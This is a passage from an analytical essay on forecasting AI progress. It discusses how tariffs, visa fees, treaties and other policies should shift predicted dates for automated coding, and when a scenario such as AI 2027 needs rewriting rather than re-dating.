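These results support revising a forecast by a week or two after a tariff, instead of waiting until several policies justify a large change. If the chance of an Automated Coder rises by 20 percentage points in a year, as it does between 2027 and 2028 in the no-slowdown column above, a ten-day delay takes about half a point off the chance for any given date that year. A delay of 2.4 months takes off four points. Rounding to the nearest 5% would erase the half-point change, so keeping an unrounded running total prevents a series of small delays from being lost.

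The tournament is an imperfect guide to forecasting when AI developments will happen, though. Each season lasted nine or ten months, so participants soon learned how accurate they had been, while people who forecast AI for the 2030s may wait years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast accurately over short periods also do so over five to eight years.

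*Long range subjective probability* reports that the political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier study had trouble doing better than base rates when they predicted policy changes, and that their accuracy fell as events became more distant. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Before giving a new restriction a 90% chance of lasting, a forecaster should check how many earlier restrictions lasted. The visa fee and the April 2025 tariffs both ran into trouble in court, and although two cases are too few to estimate a percentage, they are a good reason for caution.

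Forecasts of AI progress can become outdated quickly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The medians for experts and superforecasters were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, compared with a measured 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Most of the progress that the panel had expected to take about eight months had happened within weeks. When forecasts can be wrong by months, a policy effect of ten days matters little to the accuracy of the final date, though it still helps explain why the date moved.

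AI systems could revise such forecasts every day, but the evidence on whether they do it well is mixed. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that models responded no better to news when researchers also showed them the current human forecast, which should have been a strong clue. More recent systems improve their forecasts as they do research. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), one system's average error score over 229 questions fell from 0.200 for its first recorded estimates to 0.160 for its last, with little change in the final quarter of its work. But that experiment measured how research on a question improves a forecast, and improving a forecast through research is easier than judging how much one new policy should change it.

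### Asking about each policy separately

Two forecasters can give the same date for different reasons. Suppose one gives a 50% chance to a rule that would delay automated coding by six months, and another gives a 10% chance to a rule that would delay it by 30. Both forecasts already include three months of expected delay. If the government adopts the rule, the first forecaster should make the date three months later and the second should make it 27 months later. Readers can't tell this from the overall dates, so each forecaster should publish the probability of the policy and the date they expect if it is adopted.

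In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They asked for forecasts of the American economy, first overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each scenario. They also asked how six policies would change economic growth and employment, both overall and under rapid progress.

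Economists gave an average 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet their overall forecasts stayed close to past trends. Experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from their views on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from their views on how fast AI would improve. Overall forecasts alone could not have separated these two sources of disagreement.

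Forecasters of AI timelines should also separate the probability of a treaty from its effect on AI progress. If they disagree mainly about whether a treaty is likely, more research on diplomacy would help them most. If they agree about that but disagree about what developers could achieve with less compute, they need better evidence on research bottlenecks. The Economic Effects survey doesn't show which disagreement applies to automated coding, because its questions were about the economy.

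Conditional forecasts are hard to check afterwards. If a government adopts a rule, nobody can observe when automated coding would have arrived without it. Forecasters can partly address this by also predicting an input to AI progress, such as how many chips a company will install within a year under each policy. They can compare the prediction for the adopted policy with the actual number long before automated coding arrives.

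### When to rewrite the scenario

A detailed scenario is harder to revise than a single predicted date, because its events depend on one another. A forecaster can move the dates if a policy delays every step by a few weeks and leaves the same people with the same reasons to act, but has to rewrite the story if the policy changes who leads, what they want or which events can still happen.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar distinction to build the scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. It defined possible futures by nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the American lead over China is less than a year. The 512 combinations of answers were too many to write up, so the team discarded the implausible ones and grouped the rest. Within each group, the team asked whether changing one answer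 altered what the scenario meant for decision-makers or was only a minor variation.

One of the nine questions is about a binding international agreement to restrict AI development. The team left out chip shortages, the outcome of the 2024 American election and the quality of companies' security because it thought they acted mainly by changing the answers to other questions. By this standard, a tariff changes how soon AI automates research within the same scenario, while a treaty requires a different scenario.

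However, whether a policy change requires rewriting a scenario depends on the plot. The team left security out of its nine questions, but in AI 2027 the theft of a model leads Washington to take a larger role in OpenBrain's affairs. Security good enough to prevent the theft would require rewriting that scenario even if the date of automated coding stayed the same. The visa fee would not, since it doesn't change the theft, the rivalry or the government's motives. China's failure to merge its leading companies requires rewriting the chapters about China, but gives little reason to change the American dates.

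Gradual changes can also add up to make a scenario outdated, even without a single decisive policy. The Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 scenarios because AI capabilities, investment, adoption and geopolitics had all changed a great deal. It kept its main questions about the future almost unchanged but rewrote all the evidence behind them. It did not estimate how likely each new scenario was, so anyone combining them into one forecast has to supply the probabilities.

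Moving every date by the same amount also fails when some events, such as a change of president, happen on fixed dates. AI 2027 has one American president from its start until late 2027, when the story splits into two endings. If the events before the split slipped past January 2029, a new president would be making the decisions about export controls, security and a possible slowdown, and might make them differently.
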